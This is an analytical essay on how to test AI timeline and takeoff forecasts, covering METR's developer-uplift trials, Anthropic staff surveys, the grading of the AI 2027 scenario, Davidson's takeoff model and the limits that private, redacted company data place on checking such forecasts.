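The method that gives absurd results for the past also gives much faster research in the years before a superhuman coder, which makes the forecast date earlier. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025, its forecast moved later, and it attributed two years of that delay to less help from AI before full coding automation.

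titotal's hindcast of time horizons went no better. With AI's help to research included, the superexponential curve with median inputs did not match METR's past measurements at all, and the exponential curve matched them only loosely. The limitation of both hindcasts is that they used median inputs, while the forecast came from thousands of runs with different inputs. Some of those runs may fit the past well. The modellers could have kept only those, much as they later filtered the AI Futures Model to match METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress.

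A bad hindcast is a good reason to look for a fault in the model, but a successful one is only weak evidence for the model if it was built on the same data. Suppose a correct model would fit the past with 95% probability, and a wrong model would fit it with 90% probability after its builders had adjusted it. A good fit is then only about 1.06 times as likely if the model is correct as if it is wrong, so it should barely raise confidence in the model. If the same models had to predict data their builders hadn't seen, the probabilities might be 80% and 30%, which would make success about 2.7 times as likely for the correct model.

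Hiding the most recent data from the model, as Roodman did with economic history, helps somewhat. But AI forecasters chose the form of their models knowing what happened in 2024 and 2025. The only sure way to avoid this problem is to publish predictions and wait for the results.

### Trials, surveys and code as measures of uplift

Researchers can also test a model's components separately. Coding uplift is a good candidate, because AC forecasts depend heavily on it and several groups have tried to measure it.

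METR's trials are the most rigorous attempts to measure how AI affects software developers' speed. Developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second trial, begun in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones.

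In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that it considered the second trial's results unreliable. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

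Withholding even one task can substantially lower the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. The full list takes 110 hours by hand and 83 with AI, an uplift of 1.33. If the developer withholds the last task, the measured uplift is only 1.11. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because the tasks that people most dislike doing by hand are the ones where AI helps most. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and trials in which each developer either always or never uses AI.

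Surveys avoid the problem of refusals but depend on people's guesses about how long they would have taken without AI. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2 in a survey from around the start of 2026, and about 4 in the spring. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model put it at about 12 in October, twice what staff had reported a few months before with an earlier model. These answers came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

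A third approach starts from the amount of code people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, in a note that not everyone at METR agrees with, estimated what this means for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

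$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

Different assumptions about how well extra code can replace other work barely change this result. Assuming that AI helps less with the most important code lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. The bigger risk is that eight times as much code isn't eight times as useful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about 2. Researchers may also use AI to write code they wouldn't have written by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

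The table converts METR's results into uplift (19% more time is an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84).

| Estimate | Period | Uplift | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | February to June 2025 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| METR's second trial, new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |
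| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code | Spring 2026 | 2.5 | |
| Anthropic staff survey | Spring 2026 | 4 | |
| Anthropic staff polls | October 2026 | 12 | |

The gain from AI was 0.04 for the second trial's new developers and 3 in the spring survey, a 75-fold difference. Measurement error doesn't explain all of this difference. Anthropic's staff had newer models and probably more practice with them, and Kwa's figure covers all of a researcher's work, not just coding. Still, the choice of estimate can matter more than everything else in a forecast. If AC requires an uplift of 20 and the gain doubles every five months, an uplift of 12 in October 2026 would put AC in about February 2027.

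METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall progress offers a rough check on these figures. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the speed of research equals labour uplift to the power 0.55, multiplied by computation to the power 0.45. Lifland and colleagues' figure for AI's effect on the pace of progress, 1.7, then corresponds to a labour uplift of

$$1.7^{1/0.55} \approx 2.6.$$

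This is close to Kwa's estimate. If AI caused the same share of the acceleration at either end of METR's range, which runs from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, the uplift would be between about 1.5 and 4.9. An uplift of 12 would imply that AI had made progress nearly four times as fast, which is well outside METR's range. The polls could still be partly right, because work that staff did in October may not yet have shown up in finished models.

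Outsiders can check public code, but it doesn't give them a figure for uplift. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each change. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors made changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work on 8% of their active days, up from 2% a year earlier. The size of the increase is uncertain because the 2% comes from only 101 active days, and the share was below 1% in the third quarter of 2025.

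The three AI judges ranked the changes in almost the same order, but on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the estimated hours as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. These data are evidence that uplift rose within software engineering, but they can't show whether average uplift is nearer 1.5 or 4, or how much the extra code was worth.

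### The grading of AI 2027

Correct predictions of intermediate results can also be a reason to trust a model. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for publishing a date for powerful AI, but says it would have been better if the company had also predicted what would happen on the way. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario did include such predictions, and the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares them with what happened.

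They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means progress as fast as in the scenario. The overall pace was about 0.65. The individual results varied widely:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

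The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of its clearest misses. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

Some grades depend on choices the predictions left open. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve published with the scenario. That widely shared curve contained an error, and titotal had pointed out that it didn't come from the model at all. The first figure is the right one for testing the model, and the second is right for judging what the public saw.

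The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computation, they were averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66% of the predicted pace. Taken individually, the predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58% of the predicted pace it would begin in about April 2028, and at 84% in about May 2027.

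By August 2026 the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Some of the rise was real, but the set of measures had also changed. Lifland and colleagues had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computation. They also didn't grade the computing budget of China's leading company, because they lacked data. Their largest numerical miss was on public concern about AI, which hadn't grown as predicted, according to a survey. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges its companies' AI projects in mid-2026, but they thought this had not yet happened.

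The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the most important measure, AI's uplift to research, had one of the worst scores. Its pace was only 17% in the February grading, and the higher overall figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came from a change in their estimate of the starting point. They had written the scenario before METR's first trial and had overestimated uplift in early 2025. They thought that by the end of 2025 uplift had risen to about the level they had originally estimated for early 2025. Measured from that original estimate, this is almost no progress, even if uplift had grown about as fast as they expected.

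Their explanation is reasonable, but much of the grade depends on the judgement of the people being graded. They chose the measures and the weights, and for uplift they also estimated the result. Readers complained that some qualitative predictions were too vague to grade. One noted that the scenario describes companies updating their models "frequently" but doesn't specify how often. To their credit, the forecasters published a spreadsheet of the grades, reported their misses, and in February used the less flattering method of averaging. It would be fairer for someone else to apply measures and weights that the forecasters had fixed before the results were known.

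The uplift grade had looked far behind the scenario in February 2026, but by November it was ahead. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as it does five months later in the scenario. The change may reflect a real acceleration, a better measurement or an overestimate by METR, and the grade alone isn't enough to determine which.

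Even a perfect score on the predictions checked so far would mostly test the first half of *AI 2027*. A reader of Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of an abrupt takeoff afterwards. The AI Futures Project stretches the scenario to fit the observed pace, which assumes that the second story will follow the first. At 65% of the original pace, this method puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February, the project guessed that evidence up to the end of 2026 would leave it hard to be very confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

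### How new data moved the Full Takeoff Model

A model's inputs can be checked before its main forecast can. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but measured growth was 10.7-fold. When Crox recalculated the model with the measured rate, its date for AGI moved from the early 2040s to about 2030.

Over two years, those rates multiply effective compute by 114 and 13. So by 2025, two years after Davidson published the model, effective compute was almost nine times higher than the inputs implied. Estimates of algorithmic progress are rough, but the gap was large enough that anyone who compared the inputs with new data each year could have found it without waiting for AGI.

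The revision corrected the inputs but left the equations unchanged, so the 2030 date shows what those equations give when effective compute grows faster and doesn't confirm the forecast. Testing the equations would require measuring how much AI can do at a given level of effective compute. Davidson assumed that AI able to do all of the economy's cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that increase takes just under four years, or about a year and a half if feedback shortens it as much as in his simulations. For AGI to arrive in 2030, AI would therefore have to reach the 20% level at some point between about 2026 and 2028. Economists could try to measure that share now, although they would first have to agree on what counts as being able to do a task.

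### Evidence that separates rival models

A correct prediction gives little reason to favor a model over rivals that predicted the same thing. The strength of the evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the factor in Bayes' rule that compares how probable the observation was under each model.

Greenblatt (2025) gives an example in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonably strong arguments that AI would progress very fast in 2025, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and training much larger models. If those arguments were right, the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. METR's figure for GPT-5, released that month, was a little over two hours. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days, but without any very large jumps.

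When an observation would be strong evidence for a theory, failing to see it is often only modest evidence against the theory. Suppose an eight-hour horizon by August had a 50% chance under a theory of very fast progress and a 2% chance under a theory of steady progress. Someone who started with 20% on the fast theory should have moved to 86% if the eight-hour horizon had appeared. It didn't, and the likelihood ratio for that outcome was 0.50 to 0.98, so they should have moved to about 11%.

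Forecasters disagree about how much evidence of this kind will appear before takeoff. Second Thoughts first claimed that the explosive view of AI and a more gradual view make the same predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland objected that plenty of evidence would appear earlier, though it would need careful interpretation and he worried that people wouldn't update on it. The newsletter then revised its claim to say that the predictions do not diverge "much". Some already do. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for 2025, for example on the mathematics test FrontierMath, than people who expected it later. Revenue or the results of real research projects would be more informative than test scores if forecasters disagree only about what the scores are worth in real work.

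It must also be possible for evidence to count against a model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time for time horizons because new measurements showed faster growth. He also cut the horizon required for AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. Anyone can inspect the data behind the first change. The second change reduced the required growth by about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new pace, based on an impression. If forecasters can change the requirement whenever a new AI seems better or worse than expected, no series of time-horizon measurements can count clearly against the model. Forecasters can help by saying in advance what would surprise them. *Quickly, There's No Time*, for example, states that it would be surprising but not shocking if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to a Superhuman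 AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Useful evidence arrives faster for timeline models than for takeoff models. Nearly every major release brings new figures for time horizon, revenue and benchmark scores, so timeline forecasters can check their predictions several times a year. The most important inputs to a takeoff model describe conditions that don't exist yet, such as how much research improves when AI labour is plentiful but chips are still scarce. Today's uplift gives only indirect evidence about these inputs. METR looked for bottlenecks that could stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of them changed several times during the work and that METR isn't confident in this conclusion.

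### Measurement limits and private data

Some of the most useful comparisons can't be made because the tests are too easy. A typical run of the April 2025 model that matches the pace of *AI 2027* reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In the newer AI Futures Model, a run set to the same pace reaches about a year, according to the AI Futures Project. The predictions differ by a factor of about 17, so they should be easy to tell apart, but METR's suite has no task over 30 hours and can't measure either horizon.

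Uncertain measurements weaken the evidence even when a test is hard enough. Suppose one takeoff model predicts that AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7 in late 2026, and another predicts 1.2, roughly what Greenblatt had expected for the year. A measurement of 1.7 with a typical error of 10% favours the first model by about 400 to 1. With a typical error of 25%, which is closer to METR's own uncertainty, the ratio falls to 2.6 to 1.

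The choice of analysis could reverse the result. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If the right figure is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.3. With an error of 25%, a multiplier of 1.3 would favour the slower model by 1.6 to 1. The baseline is also uncertain, because METR thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

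Outsiders can't easily tell which analysis is best because much of the evidence is private. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The argument fails only when the unreleased models are included. METR's researchers saw results for those models during an 11-week investigation that also included interviews with about 15 employees.

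Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers disclose that the company removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. They add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where other experts might have reached a different conclusion.

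Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it applies most strongly to the data that would best test a takeoff model. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR's access depends on company policy, which critics see as a limit on its independence. Cotra, who now works at METR, has called for far more and better concrete evidence. McCandlish said that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress, but outsiders can test the rival models against it only if it includes some of the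 data missing from METR's report.
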